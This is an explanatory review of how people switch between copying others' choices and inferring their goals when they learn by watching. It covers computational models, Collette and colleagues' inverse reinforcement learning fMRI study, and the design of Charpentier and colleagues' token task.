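# Copying actions or inferring goals: how people switch between imitation and emulation when they learn by watching others

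## Two ways to learn from watching someone choose

Observational learning is learning from what other people do instead of from one's own trial and error. It can work in more than one way, and these can lead to different choices. Suppose a newcomer to a town watches a neighbour walk to the station on a wet morning. The neighbour follows the main road instead of a shorter path through the park. If the newcomer copies the neighbour the next morning, when it is dry, they will take the main road too. But they may instead infer that the neighbour wanted to reach the station with clean shoes, and choose the park path because in dry weather it is a quicker way to do the same.

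The newcomer is the observer, who learns by watching, and the neighbour is the demonstrator. In experiments, the demonstrator is often a simulated agent. Imitation means choosing what the demonstrator chose, without inferring why. Emulation means inferring the demonstrator's goal and then choosing the action that best serves it. Both terms refer to choices between options, such as routes or slot machines, not to fine movements of the hand or face. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) drew the distinction in much the same terms in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, the first brain-imaging study of how people switch between the two strategies. The final version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), includes the restriction to choices in its title.

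Neither strategy is always better. Copying takes little effort, and it lets the observer benefit from things only the demonstrator knows. If the neighbour avoids the park because people get robbed there, a newcomer who guessed that the reason was mud does worse than one who copied. But copying goes wrong when circumstances change or when the two people want different things. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had people learn from demonstrators whose tastes in food differed from their own. They point out that imitation works well mainly when the observer can assume similar preferences.

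### The older meaning of "emulation"

Psychologists who study animals and young children have used the same two words for longer, and in a different sense. Froese and Leavens (2014) set out the usual scheme in *The direct perception hypothesis*. A learner who copies the demonstrator's movements without understanding their goal is mimicking, and one who copies them and understands the goal is imitating. Emulation is achieving the same result in a different way. In this scheme, imitation requires insight into the goal, but researchers disagree about whether emulation does. For example, an animal that sees an open box and a piece of food may try to open the next box without considering what the demonstrator intended.

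That disagreement has led to finer labels. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* reports that Huang and Charman divided emulation into four kinds, according to whether the learner picks up on how an object moved, what the object can do, the end state alone, or a goal the learner attributes to the demonstrator. Whiten and colleagues then separated goal emulation from result emulation, which doesn't require attributing a goal. Most of what the cockatoos did fit the label of result emulation.

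Experiments with infants show why behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a learner has inferred. *Neural Mechanisms of Observational Learning* (Kang, Pineda Hernández and Mei, 2021) describes a study in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel with the head. A week later, 67% of them used their own heads. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports a variation by Gergely, Bekkering and Kiraly. Infants copied the head movement when the adult's hands lay free on the table, but used their hands when the adult had pretended to be cold and wrapped up in a cloth, hands included. On the older scheme, the first group imitated and the second emulated. But the usual interpretation is that infants this young already take the adult's reasons into account, and an infant can do that and still copy the head movement.

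People also over-imitate, meaning they repeat steps that plainly contribute nothing to the result. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Horner and Whiten first observed this in three- and four-year-olds who were getting a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, and later studies found it in adults and in several cultures. Froese and Leavens mention a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after seeing a demonstrator twist it 16 times. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that chimpanzees copy every step about as often as children do when they cannot see how the apparatus works. When they can see how it works, chimpanzees tend to drop the useless steps, while children keep them. Over-imitation may be less universal among humans than it seems, though. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the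 Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, observed that every non-Western population in the earlier studies had a history of close contact with Western cultures.

Children over-imitate even though they can pick out the useless actions as "silly". They continue these actions after being told to leave them out and protest when another person skips them, so confusion does not explain the behaviour. A common explanation is that they see the actions as a social norm, the way the task is supposed to be done. Froese and Leavens generalise this, arguing that people attend to the exact means of an action when they cannot tell what it is for. Their argument is based on other researchers' experiments and concerns customs and rituals more than choices between options, but it suggests that people may also copy choices when they cannot tell what the demonstrator wants.

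The older literature often treats faithful copying as the human speciality and emulation as what apes do. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* notes that early results supported this view and later ones complicated it. Experiments on choice nearly reverse the ranking, because emulation requires inferring a hidden goal, while imitation requires only remembering what the demonstrator did. A reader who applies the older sense to the newer studies could take "this person emulates more" to mean that the person thinks less about the demonstrator's mind, when it means that the person thinks more about it. From here on, this report uses "emulation" only in the newer sense.

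### Learning from rewards that others receive

Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, use "emulation" in a third sense, to mean learning from the rewards that other people get, and call goal inference "higher-order emulation". Learning from others' rewards is better treated separately, as vicarious reward learning, in which the observer learns from another person's reward as if it were the observer's own. Their example is a group of Adélie penguins that waits at the water's edge until one bird dives. If no predator appears, the others follow.

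In vicarious reward learning, the observer doesn't have to work out what the demonstrator wants but must see the outcome, so the newcomer would have to see how the neighbour's walk turned out. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* lists vicarious reward learning, action imitation, and inference about others' beliefs and intentions as the three strategies in current theories. People mix the three freely in real life. An experimenter who wants to compare imitation with emulation has to rule out vicarious learning, so both Collette and colleagues and Charpentier and colleagues hid the demonstrator's rewards from the observer.

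### Putting a learner into equations

Much of the evidence comes from computational models, sets of equations that turn what a person has seen into a predicted choice. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe their purpose as probing the algorithms that underlie behaviour. The basic quantity in many of them is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learner shifts the expectation by some fraction of that gap, and the fraction is the learning rate, α. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the rule:

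new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

If a person values an option at 0.4 and it gives a reward of 1, the prediction error is 0.6. A learning rate of 0.2 moves the value to 0.52, and a learning rate of 0.9 moves it to 0.94. A high rate therefore makes the value depend almost entirely on the latest outcome, while a low rate spreads the influence over many past outcomes.

The same equation describes different kinds of learning, depending on what is used as the outcome. If the outcome is a reward that someone else received, the equation describes vicarious reward learning. *Developmental Changes in Learning* gives it in that form. If the outcome is the demonstrator's choice (1 for the option chosen, a lower number for the option passed over), the equation describes imitation. Burke and colleagues separated the two errors in an experiment that Kang and colleagues review, partly by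 including a condition in which participants saw the other player's actions but not the outcomes. Imitation that uses this equation to build up a value for each action is called action-value imitation. A simpler version, one-step imitation, repeats the demonstrator's most recent choice that is still available.

Values are not yet choices, since people do not always pick the option they value most. The softmax rule converts a difference in value into a probability:

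P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The inverse temperature, β, measures how closely choices follow values. If A is worth 0.2 more than B, a person with a β of 3 chooses A about 65% of the time, and one with a β of 10 chooses it about 88% of the time.

To emulate, the observer has to infer a goal they cannot see. Most models do this with Bayesian updating. They start with a probability for each possible goal, multiply it by how likely the observed action would be under that goal, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the newcomer thinks the neighbour is equally likely to care about clean shoes or safety. A neighbour who cares about shoes would take the main road on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, while one who cares about safety would take it on 80% of all days. Seeing the neighbour on the main road on a wet day doesn't change these probabilities,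 since the choice is equally likely under both goals. Seeing it on a dry day changes them to 20% for shoes and 80% for safety.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains in such a set of probabilities. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely goals give an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. Probabilities of 20% and 80% give about 0.72 bits, and certainty gives 0.

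Inverse reinforcement learning means working back from observed choices to the rewards or goals that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to choices. Collette and colleagues trace the inverse approach to artificial intelligence research. Observers have to infer different things in different experiments. In Collette and colleagues' food experiment, observers knew what the demonstrator liked and had to infer what each slot machine delivered. In Charpentier and colleagues' token task, observers could see each machine's odds and had to infer the demonstrator's goal.

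Once there are several models, researchers have to decide which describes people best. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, will usually fit better, partly because it also fits the noise. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for them:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choices, and a lower BIC is better. For 80 choices, a model with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −45 has a BIC of 98.8. A model with four parameters and a log-likelihood of −42 fits more closely but has a worse BIC of 101.5. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge warn that the BIC tends to penalise complex models too heavily. Held-out prediction is a useful check. Researchers fit the model to part of the data, such as nine tenths of the choices, and measure how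 well it predicts the rest. With two options, guessing is right about half the time. Both methods rank only the models that researchers include, so the best-ranked model can still be wrong about how people learn.

### From choices to brain signals

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Older studies typically compared average responses, such as those to faces and to houses. In model-based fMRI, researchers fit a model to a person's choices, use it to compute a quantity for every trial, such as a prediction error, and look for regions whose signal rises and falls with that quantity. A match does not show that the region's activity causes the behaviour.

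Researchers can test so many places in the brain that some will match by chance. A region of interest is an area they choose in advance and whose signal they average. Charpentier and colleagues used eight, which they registered publicly before collecting data for the second of their two studies. Seven were spheres with a radius of 8 millimetres, and the eighth was the caudate, a structure in the dorsal striatum. They chose these regions based on earlier findings on social inference and on the control of learning, some of which also appear in a review by Gariépy, Watson and colleagues (2014), *Social learning in humans and other animals*.

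| Region | Where it lies | What earlier work linked it to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ), left and right | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Understanding intentions; learning about other people's traits | Gariépy and colleagues; Collette and colleagues |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | Upper inner surface of the frontal lobe | Inferring hidden intentions; the value of an option to someone else | Collette and colleagues |
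| Medial orbitofrontal cortex | Underside of the frontal lobe, near the midline | Thinking about other minds; the value of options, chiefly in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Charpentier and colleagues; Lockwood and Klein-Flügge |
| Pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), with the dorsal anterior cingulate | Inner surface of the frontal lobe, in front of the motor areas | Revising beliefs after watching a choice; recalling learned rules | Charpentier and colleagues; Kang and colleagues |
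| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), left and right | Lower outer side of the frontal lobe | The reliability of competing ways to learn from one's own rewards; recalling learned rules | Charpentier and colleagues; Kang and colleagues |
| Dorsal striatum | Deep in the brain | Goal-directed learning by trial and error | Kang and colleagues |

The TPJ and dmPFC are the main parts of the mentalizing network, the regions that are active when people think about others' minds. For imitation, Charpentier and colleagues expected signals in the premotor cortex, the inferior parietal cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. This expectation comes from research on mirror neurons, cells in the frontal cortex of macaques that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform the same action. The anterior insula, which Kang and colleagues associate with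 monitoring errors, also appears in later results.

Most of these regions have more than one function, which limits how well activity in a region can identify a person's strategy. In *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults*, the dmPFC responded when another person's outcomes were worse than expected, and it responded more strongly in adults than in children. This is vicarious reward learning, but the region is best known for its role in reasoning about intentions. Findings on the striatum conflict. Morishita and Suzuki cite studies in which its activity followed prediction errors about other people's rewards, and a meta-analysis in which it did not. Brain signals are therefore most useful as a second line of evidence, alongside a model that already predicts the person's choices.

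### Which strategy is in control

Charpentier and colleagues considered two ways people might choose when imitation and emulation disagree. People might use a constant mix, with each strategy contributing a fixed share to every choice. Or they might use arbitration, a process that sets how much each strategy controls behaviour at a given moment. The two are hard to distinguish using averages, because a person who copies on a random half of occasions and a person who copies exactly when the demonstrator's goal is unclear can copy equally often. The evidence therefore has to come from individual trials.

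When people learn from their own rewards, they can repeat whatever was rewarded before (model-free learning) or plan from their knowledge of how the environment works (model-based learning). Earlier studies had found that the brain arbitrates between the two by shifting control towards whichever is currently making the more reliable predictions, and that the vlPFC and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carry signals that compare them. It was unknown whether something similar happens when people learn by watching and, if so, what shifts control between copying and goal inference from one choice to the next.

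## Inferring hidden payoffs from someone with different tastes

When two people want the same things, copying and inference often lead to the same choice, so researchers can tell little from an observer's choices about how the observer learned. Collette and colleagues separated the two strategies by pairing each observer with one demonstrator who shared their tastes in food and one who had opposite tastes. Observers then used what they had inferred about the options to get the food they wanted. This is inverse reinforcement learning, but it differs slightly from emulation as defined earlier because the observer pursues their own goal, not the demonstrator's.

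The researchers recruited 50 adults and excluded seven because of head movement or technical problems in the scanner, which left 43. Each observer first ranked ten foods by choosing between them in pairs, and the researchers built the two demonstrators from that ranking. Observers met the demonstrators in separate sessions and began each session by watching that demonstrator choose between foods. When tested before the main game, every observer could rank the foods as each demonstrator would and knew which demonstrator had tastes similar to their own.

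In the main game, three slot machines gave out the same three foods: the demonstrator's favourite, a middling one and the least liked. Each machine had its own fixed odds of giving each food, which neither player knew at the start. Two machines appeared on each trial. In each session, the observer watched the demonstrator choose on 100 trials and chose alone on 50. The observer's screen never showed the food, even after the observer's own choices, but the observer knew that the demonstrator could see what each choice had produced. At the end, the researchers picked one of the observer's choices at random, drew a food using that machine's odds and asked the observer to eat it.

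The demonstrators were computer simulations, although observers believed they were watching live video of two men called Franky and Andrew. For each simulated demonstrator, the favourite food was worth 3, the second favourite 2 and the least liked 1. The simulation learned the machines' values from prediction errors and chose machines using the softmax rule. Its learning rate and inverse temperature were the same in both conditions, so the dissimilar demonstrator was no less skilled than the similar one.

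### Giving imitation a fair chance

Suppose an observer prefers crisps to biscuits and biscuits to olives, while the dissimilar demonstrator has the opposite preferences. The demonstrator gradually settles on the machine that gives the most olives, so an observer who copies that choice will mostly get olives too. Pure imitation therefore works with the similar demonstrator but fails badly with the dissimilar one. Showing that people do better than this would prove little, so Collette and colleagues compared them with a stronger version of imitation.

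Their imitation model is a form of action-value imitation. Each machine starts at a value of 0.5, which moves towards 1 whenever the demonstrator picks that machine. When it is the observer's turn, the model adjusts these copied values with an inversion parameter, θ:

value to the observer = (1 − θ) × copied value + θ × (1 − copied value)

If θ is 0, the observer copies. If θ is 1, the values flip, so a machine with a copied value of 0.8 is worth 0.2 to the observer. If θ is 0.5, every machine is worth 0.5 and the observer can only guess. An observer with a high θ avoids whatever the dissimilar demonstrator chooses, without knowing what the machines pay.

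The update rule's weakness is that it can only raise values. Suppose the demonstrator picks the three machines 57, 33 and 10 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, their values end up at about 1.00, 0.98 and 0.83, so the first two are almost equal. Collette and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the value of the machine the demonstrator passes over, using a separate learning rate. In a further model, observers learn how the demonstrator ranks the machines without considering the foods inside them.

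### Working back from choices to odds

An observer using inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate nine probabilities, one for each food from each machine. The ideal Bayesian method considers every sequence of foods the demonstrator might have received. For each sequence, the observer works out what the demonstrator would have believed after each food, how likely the observed choices would be given those beliefs, and how likely the sequence itself was. The observer then combines the results across all the sequences.

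Collette and colleagues judged this impossible to compute in practice. With three foods and 100 observed choices there are 3^100 possible sequences, or about 5 × 10^47, and for each one the observer would have to consider every set of odds the machines might have. They therefore used an approximation that keeps only a best guess of the odds and adjusts it after each choice:

1. List the foods in the demonstrator's order of preference, and give each position a constant (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃).
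2. Multiply the chosen machine's odds by these constants. Its estimated odds shift towards foods that the demonstrator likes.
3. Multiply the odds of the machine the demonstrator passed over by the same constants in reverse order. Its estimated odds shift towards foods that the demonstrator dislikes.
4. Leave the third machine, which was not on offer, as it was.
5. When it is the observer's turn, combine the estimated odds with the observer's own tastes to value each machine.

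This example uses constants of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an observer who starts by thinking that every food is equally likely. The table shows the estimates after the dissimilar demonstrator has made one choice. The example rescales the odds to sum to 100%, as probabilities must, although the published rule does not mention this step.

| Machine | Olives | Biscuits | Crisps | Value to an observer who scores crisps 3, biscuits 2, olives 1 |
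|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the demonstrator | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Passed over | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Not on offer | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.0 |

This observer now prefers the machine the demonstrator rejected. An observer who shared the demonstrator's tastes would hold the same beliefs about the odds but value the first machine at 2.3 and the second at 1.7. Beliefs about the machines are separate from anyone's tastes, so the same inference works with both demonstrators.

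Step 3 departs from strict Bayesian reasoning about the demonstrator, because the demonstrator learns nothing about a machine they did not play. Collette and colleagues justify the step as a shortcut. The demonstrator sometimes tries a poor machine, gets a disliked food and thinks less of that machine afterwards. The observer can't see this happen, but can see that the demonstrator chooses the machine less often than the others. Lowering the machine's estimate each time the demonstrator passes it over has roughly the same effect as seeing those bad outcomes.

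The right constants depend on the observer's initial beliefs and on how consistently the demonstrator picks the better machine. The researchers didn't know either of these from the observer's point of view, so they estimated the constants from each person's choices. They caution that the method finds odds that explain the demonstrator's behaviour well enough, but these may not be the true odds.

### What the observers chose

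Observers learned from both demonstrators. Collette and colleagues ranked the machines by their worth to the person choosing, so the observer's best machine was matched with the demonstrator's best even when these were different machines. They then compared how often the observer and the demonstrator chose the machine at each rank. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.7 with the similar demonstrator and 0.6 with the dissimilar one. An observer who only imitated would have reversed the order with the dissimilar demonstrator.

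Performance was somewhat worse with the dissimilar demonstrator, but the evidence for this is thin. The p-value was 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The journal's reviewers worried that the researchers had chosen the one-tailed test after the two-tailed result was not significant. Collette and colleagues replied that they had a natural reason to predict worse performance, since learning from someone with different tastes ought to be harder.

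Once the demonstrator's learning had levelled off, observers chose their own best machine equally often in both conditions, but with the dissimilar demonstrator they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. These two differences are a single finding. If the three possible pairs appear equally often, the machines' choice rates must add up to the same total in both conditions, so with the best machine's rate unchanged, a rise for the worst means an equal fall for the middle one. Observers who watched the dissimilar demonstrator could tell which machine was best for them but had more trouble telling the other two apart.

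Collette and colleagues argue that this asymmetry counts against imitation with inverted values, because an imperfect inversion pulls all the values towards 0.5. An observer should then choose the best machine less often, the worst more often, and the middle one equally often. But this argument assumes that copied values closely follow how often the demonstrator chooses each machine, which the basic update rule does not guarantee. In the earlier example, inverting values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.83 gives 0.00, 0.02 and 0.17. One machine stands out as best and the other two are hard to distinguish, which is similar to the pattern in the observers' choices. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence on its own.

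The formal model comparison provides stronger evidence, because it tests the update rules against each person's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning described behaviour better than imitation with inverted values in both conditions and for almost every observer. It also did better than the version of imitation that lowers the value of rejected machines, and the model that learns only the demonstrator's ranking. To check that the method could tell the two main models apart, the researchers simulated choices from each and fitted both to the results. The model that had generated the choices fit better each time.

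### Why the middle machine matters most

Both main models predicted reasonably well how often observers chose their best and worst machines. The models' predictions differed most for the middle machine when the demonstrator was dissimilar. Some observers chose that machine often and others rarely, and inverse reinforcement learning captured this variation much better than the other model.

Collette and colleagues start their explanation with the demonstrators' tastes, which were evenly spaced at 3, 2 and 1. With the odds in this experiment, even spacing leads a demonstrator to choose the middle machine about midway in frequency between the other two. An observer who copies these frequencies will also put the middle machine about midway, and flipping the values does not change that position.

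People's tastes need not be evenly spaced. In their reply to the reviewers, Collette and colleagues imagine someone who loves Cheetos, is fond of Lay's crisps and hates boiled pigs' feet. Suppose the best machine gives crisps, biscuits and olives 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the middle machine 20%, 60% and 20%, and the worst 10%, 30% and 60%. An observer who scores the foods 3, 2.8 and 1 values the middle machine at 2.48, close to the best machine's 2.74 and well above the worst machine's 1.74. Another who scores them 3, 1.2 and 1 values it at 1.52, not far above the worst machine's 1.26 and well below the best machine's 2.26. These observers could agree about the odds and still treat the middle machine very differently. Both would rank the best machine above the worst, though, because both prefer crisps to olives.

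This is also where the argument for inverse reinforcement learning is most open to doubt. The constants in the approximate rule are meant to describe how observers update their beliefs, but Collette and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can also reflect individual differences in taste. For instance, the middle constant changes how much of the middling food the model assigns to both machines on offer. The imitation models have no parameter that lets observers differ in how much they like the middling food. Inverse reinforcement learning could therefore fit the middle machine better partly because it can describe people's tastes, and not only because it describes how they learned. The Bayesian Information Criterion does not remove this concern, because it penalizes the number of parameters regardless of how flexible each one is.

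The two models also use much the same evidence. In the approximate rule, the estimated odds for a machine depend only on how many times the demonstrator has chosen it and how many times they have passed over it, not on the order of those choices. An imitation model that also learns from rejected machines uses the same record, but usually gives recent choices more weight. The main difference is that the imitation model turns the record directly into values, while the other model turns it into beliefs about food and then applies the observer's tastes.

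A cleaner test would introduce a machine that observers had seen only in a different set. Collette and colleagues point out that someone who has learned the odds could immediately compare it with the original three. Copied values would help little, because they reflect only how each machine compared with the alternatives at the time. The experiment didn't include this test, which would have required observers to use their knowledge of the foods in a way that a flexible imitation model could not easily mimic.

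### Whose values the brain signals follow

The brain scans can be used to test whether a region tracks the demonstrator's values or the observer's own, which the choices leave open. When the dissimilar demonstrator picks a machine that probably pays olives, the choice is good by the demonstrator's standards but poor by the observer's. Collette and colleagues calculated each observed choice's value to the demonstrator by multiplying the estimated odds by the demonstrator's tastes. In a region that followed the observer's own values, the signal would rise with this value in the similar condition and fall with it in the dissimilar one.

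The signal in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) rose in both conditions, with no detectable difference between them. No brain region tracked the observer's own values during observation. Collette and colleagues conclude that observers were simulating what it would be like to be the demonstrator. The signal may more simply reflect how strongly observers expected the demonstrator to choose a particular machine, because people usually choose what they value. The researchers tested something close to this by comparing the predictions of the two learning models within the dmPFC. In its front part, inverse reinforcement learning was the better explanation, with a probability above 95%.

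When the demonstrator's choice appeared, activity in other regions tracked how much the observer should have changed their mind about the chosen machine. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the estimated odds stay the same and grows the more they change. In the example above, moving from equal odds to 50%, 30% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.10 bits. The signals appeared in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the neighbouring superior temporal sulcus, the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), the dorsal striatum and the lateral prefrontal cortex. They were about equally strong with both demonstrators and spanned areas inside and outside the mentalizing network.

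When observers chose for themselves in the condition with the dissimilar demonstrator, activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex further forward than the dmPFC region instead tracked how much they valued the machine they chose. This fits the model, in which observers first interpret a choice in terms of the demonstrator's tastes and later apply their own.

In the first version of their paper, Collette and colleagues searched for effects inside 12-millimetre spheres that they had placed using their own earlier studies. The reviewers objected that this choice looked arbitrary and made the statistical test too easy to pass. The researchers replied that all the key results also passed a test that corrected for searching the whole brain, and they reported only that test in the final version.

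Collette and colleagues found no signal matching the prediction errors of their imitation model, but observers may still have imitated in a way the model did not capture. Charpentier and colleagues later found that repeating the demonstrator's most recent choice described people's choices better than slowly building up a value for each action. Collette and colleagues had not tested this simpler form of imitation.

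### From brain signal to performance

Observers with a stronger dmPFC value signal also tended to do better with the dissimilar demonstrator. Collette and colleagues scored how closely each observer's choice rates matched the demonstrator's, again ranking machines by their worth to the person choosing. A score near 1 meant that the observer did as well for themselves as the demonstrator did, while a score of 0 meant that they had just copied the demonstrator. This score had a correlation of 0.39 with signal strength, so differences in the signal account for about 15% of the differences in performance.

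Collette and colleagues report that the equivalent correlation for the TPJ was 0.17 and not statistically significant. They take this to suggest that the TPJ has a more general role in learning about hidden things in social situations, while the dmPFC helps people use what they have learned. The estimates are too imprecise to support such a sharp division. With 43 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.62 for the dmPFC and from about −0.14 to 0.45 for the TPJ, so the true correlations could easily be equal.

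Collette and colleagues found that the performance score was closely related to how often observers chose the middle machine over the worst one. An observer who disliked the middling food almost as much as the worst one had less reason to make that choice, and so might have scored poorly despite knowing the odds. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences in taste.

In *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability of observable actions*, Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the dmPFC helps people learn, by temporarily reducing its activity with magnetic pulses. Thirty people watched demonstrators choose between two images, sometimes seeing only the choices and sometimes the rewards as well. Compared with stimulation at the top of the head, pulses to the dmPFC made people worse at learning from a skilled demonstrator's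 choices when they couldn't see the rewards, and worse at predicting what that demonstrator would do. The pulses had no detectable effect on how well people learned from a demonstrator who chose at random but whose rewards they could see.

This supports a causal role for the area in learning from choices alone, but it is only partly relevant to the earlier results. The stimulated spot is about 26 millimetres behind the peak of the value signal that Collette and colleagues found. It is next to the pre-SMA, where they saw signals of belief updating. The stimulation experiment also did not give demonstrators different tastes, so observers never had to translate someone else's values into their own.

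### How far the result extends

The experiment made one part of social learning unusually easy, because observers learned the demonstrators' tastes before the game began and the researchers checked that they had them right. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* points out that outside the laboratory, a learner must either know other people's preferences or be able to infer them. If both the tastes and the payoffs are unknown, a choice can be ambiguous. Someone who keeps playing one machine might love olives and have found a machine full of them, or love crisps and have found a machine full of those. Good evidence shows that people can infer tastes from choices, starting in early childhood, but this experiment does not show that they can infer tastes and payoffs together.

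People may also take the cruder approach of giving less weight to the experience of someone whose tastes differ from their own. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), groups of four searched a grid for high rewards. Each player's rewards were laid out differently, but good areas for one player tended to be good for the others, with a correlation of about 0.6. The model that best fit the data was one in which players treated other people's results as a noisier version of their own. When the researchers cut the correlation to about 0.1, the best fit was a model in which players ignored the others' results.

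Giving other people less weight made sense in that task, where players could see one another's rewards and never had opposite payoffs. In the food experiment, it would have wasted most of the information, because a demonstrator with exactly opposite tastes is about as informative as one with identical tastes if the observer knows those tastes. Observers chose their best machine equally often in both conditions, so they did more than discount the dissimilar demonstrator. It is unclear whether they inferred which foods were in each machine or learned which machines to avoid.

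The simulated demonstrators all used the same learning rules, so differences in skill did not affect the comparison. Observers believed they were watching real people, so it is reasonable to call the learning social. But the simulations always had evenly spaced preferences and learned in a regular way, which may not be true of real people. The experiment also had no condition in which observers knew that a computer was choosing, so it cannot show whether the brain signals depend on believing that the demonstrator is a person.

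Collette and colleagues compared how well each strategy explained each observer's choices across a session. The machines' odds and the demonstrator's tastes stayed fixed throughout, so observers had little reason to change strategy partway. The comparison would not have detected such a change, because each model applied a single strategy to all 50 choices. An observer who inferred payoffs on most trials and copied on the rest could still have been classified as using inverse reinforcement learning throughout.

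## A task in which copying and goal inference give different answers

Charpentier and colleagues designed a task in which the demonstrator's goal changed repeatedly, to give observers a reason to change strategy. They used the same slot machines as Collette and colleagues' food experiment, but observers could now see the odds and not the goal.

Three machines gave out green, red and blue tokens. The proportions of the three colours on the front of each machine showed its odds of giving out each one. On every trial the computer greyed out one machine, which left two to choose from. One colour was worth 10 cents and the other two were worth nothing, but the valuable colour switched from time to time without warning. The demonstrator always knew which colour was valuable and picked the better machine for it, and the researchers told observers this.

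Participants first spent about five minutes on a version in which the computer named the valuable colour before each choice. After practising the main task, they completed eight blocks of 30 trials in the scanner. Each block had 20 trials of watching and 10 of playing, so a participant saw 160 choices and made 80. When watching, they saw the machines, then a video of the demonstrator pressing a button, and then the token that came out. When playing, they chose a machine and earned a bonus for each valuable token.

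### Why one machine is blocked

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) point out in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* that emulation can lead to a different choice from copying only when the observer and the demonstrator have different options. Blocking a machine creates this difference. If both people always had the same two machines to choose from, copying would be the right choice until the goal changed.

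The table shows one possible arrangement of the machines.

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Middle | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Right | 5% | 75% | 20% |

Suppose green is valuable and the observer sees three choices:

1. The middle machine is blocked, and the demonstrator picks left over right. The left machine is better for green and for blue, so the goal is not red.
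2. The left machine is blocked, and the demonstrator picks middle over right. The middle machine is better only for green, so the goal must be green.
3. The middle machine is blocked again, and the demonstrator picks left again, as someone who wants green would.

It is now the observer's turn, and the right machine is blocked. The demonstrator has chosen the left machine most recently and most often, so both one-step imitation and action-value imitation favour it. An observer who has inferred the goal picks the middle machine, which has a 75% chance of giving a green token, compared with 20% for the left machine. Levy and colleagues later turned the task into a fishing game and began every block with a sequence like this one.

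Which machine is blocked also affects how much an observer can learn from the demonstrator's choice. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, give an example that fits the same table. If the demonstrator picks left over right, the goal could be green or blue, but if they pick left over middle, the goal can only be blue. An observer who remembers only which machine the demonstrator chose loses this information.

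The two strategies still agree on most trials. When the goal stays the same and the observer has worked it out, one-step imitation goes wrong only if the best machine was blocked when the demonstrator last chose and the observer must now choose between it and the second-best. If the computer blocked machines at random, this would happen on one playing trial in nine. The actual share may differ because the researchers fixed the order of trials in advance, using simulations to find sequences that helped people learn. The strategies can also disagree just after the goal switches, when a copier may repeat a choice that the demonstrator made under the old goal.

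*Watch and Learn*, Caltech's account of the study, describes participants as forced to emulate whenever they couldn't play the demonstrator's machine. That is too strong, because they could still imitate by copying one of the demonstrator's earlier choices. Blocking a machine only makes it possible to tell the two strategies apart on some trials.

### Why the tokens' value is hidden

Participants saw the colour of the demonstrator's token but not whether it was worth anything, which rules out vicarious reward learning. They also saw only the colour of their own tokens, so they couldn't learn by trial and error either.

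The token's colour alone gives the observer no new information about the goal, because it depends only on chance once the demonstrator has picked a machine. In the example, a demonstrator who wants green and has to settle for the left machine will get a blue token three times out of four. Participants might still have mistakenly treated the tokens they saw most often as valuable. Charpentier and colleagues tested a model that learns this way, and it correctly predicted about 59% of held-out choices, compared with about 76% for their best model.

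### Making each strategy harder

The researchers varied two features of the task between blocks. One was volatility, how often the demonstrator's goal changed. In stable blocks the valuable colour switched once, about halfway through, and in volatile blocks it switched five times. More switches make the demonstrator's choices less consistent, so the researchers meant higher volatility to make imitation harder.

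The other was token uncertainty, or how weakly each machine was tied to one colour. In blocks with low uncertainty, each machine gave its three colours with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. In blocks with high uncertainty, the probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. High uncertainty was meant to hamper emulation by making it harder to choose a machine even when the goal was known. For an observer who is sure that green is valuable, the gap between the best and second-best machines' chances of giving green falls from 55 percentage points to 20.

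Token uncertainty does not change which machine is better for each colour, so the demonstrator makes the same choices in both conditions, and each choice rules out the same colours. Gonzalez and Chang say that the demonstrator's choices show the goal more clearly in blocks with low token uncertainty. That isn't true for an ideal observer, although real people may find it harder to tell 30% from 20% by eye than 75% from 20%.

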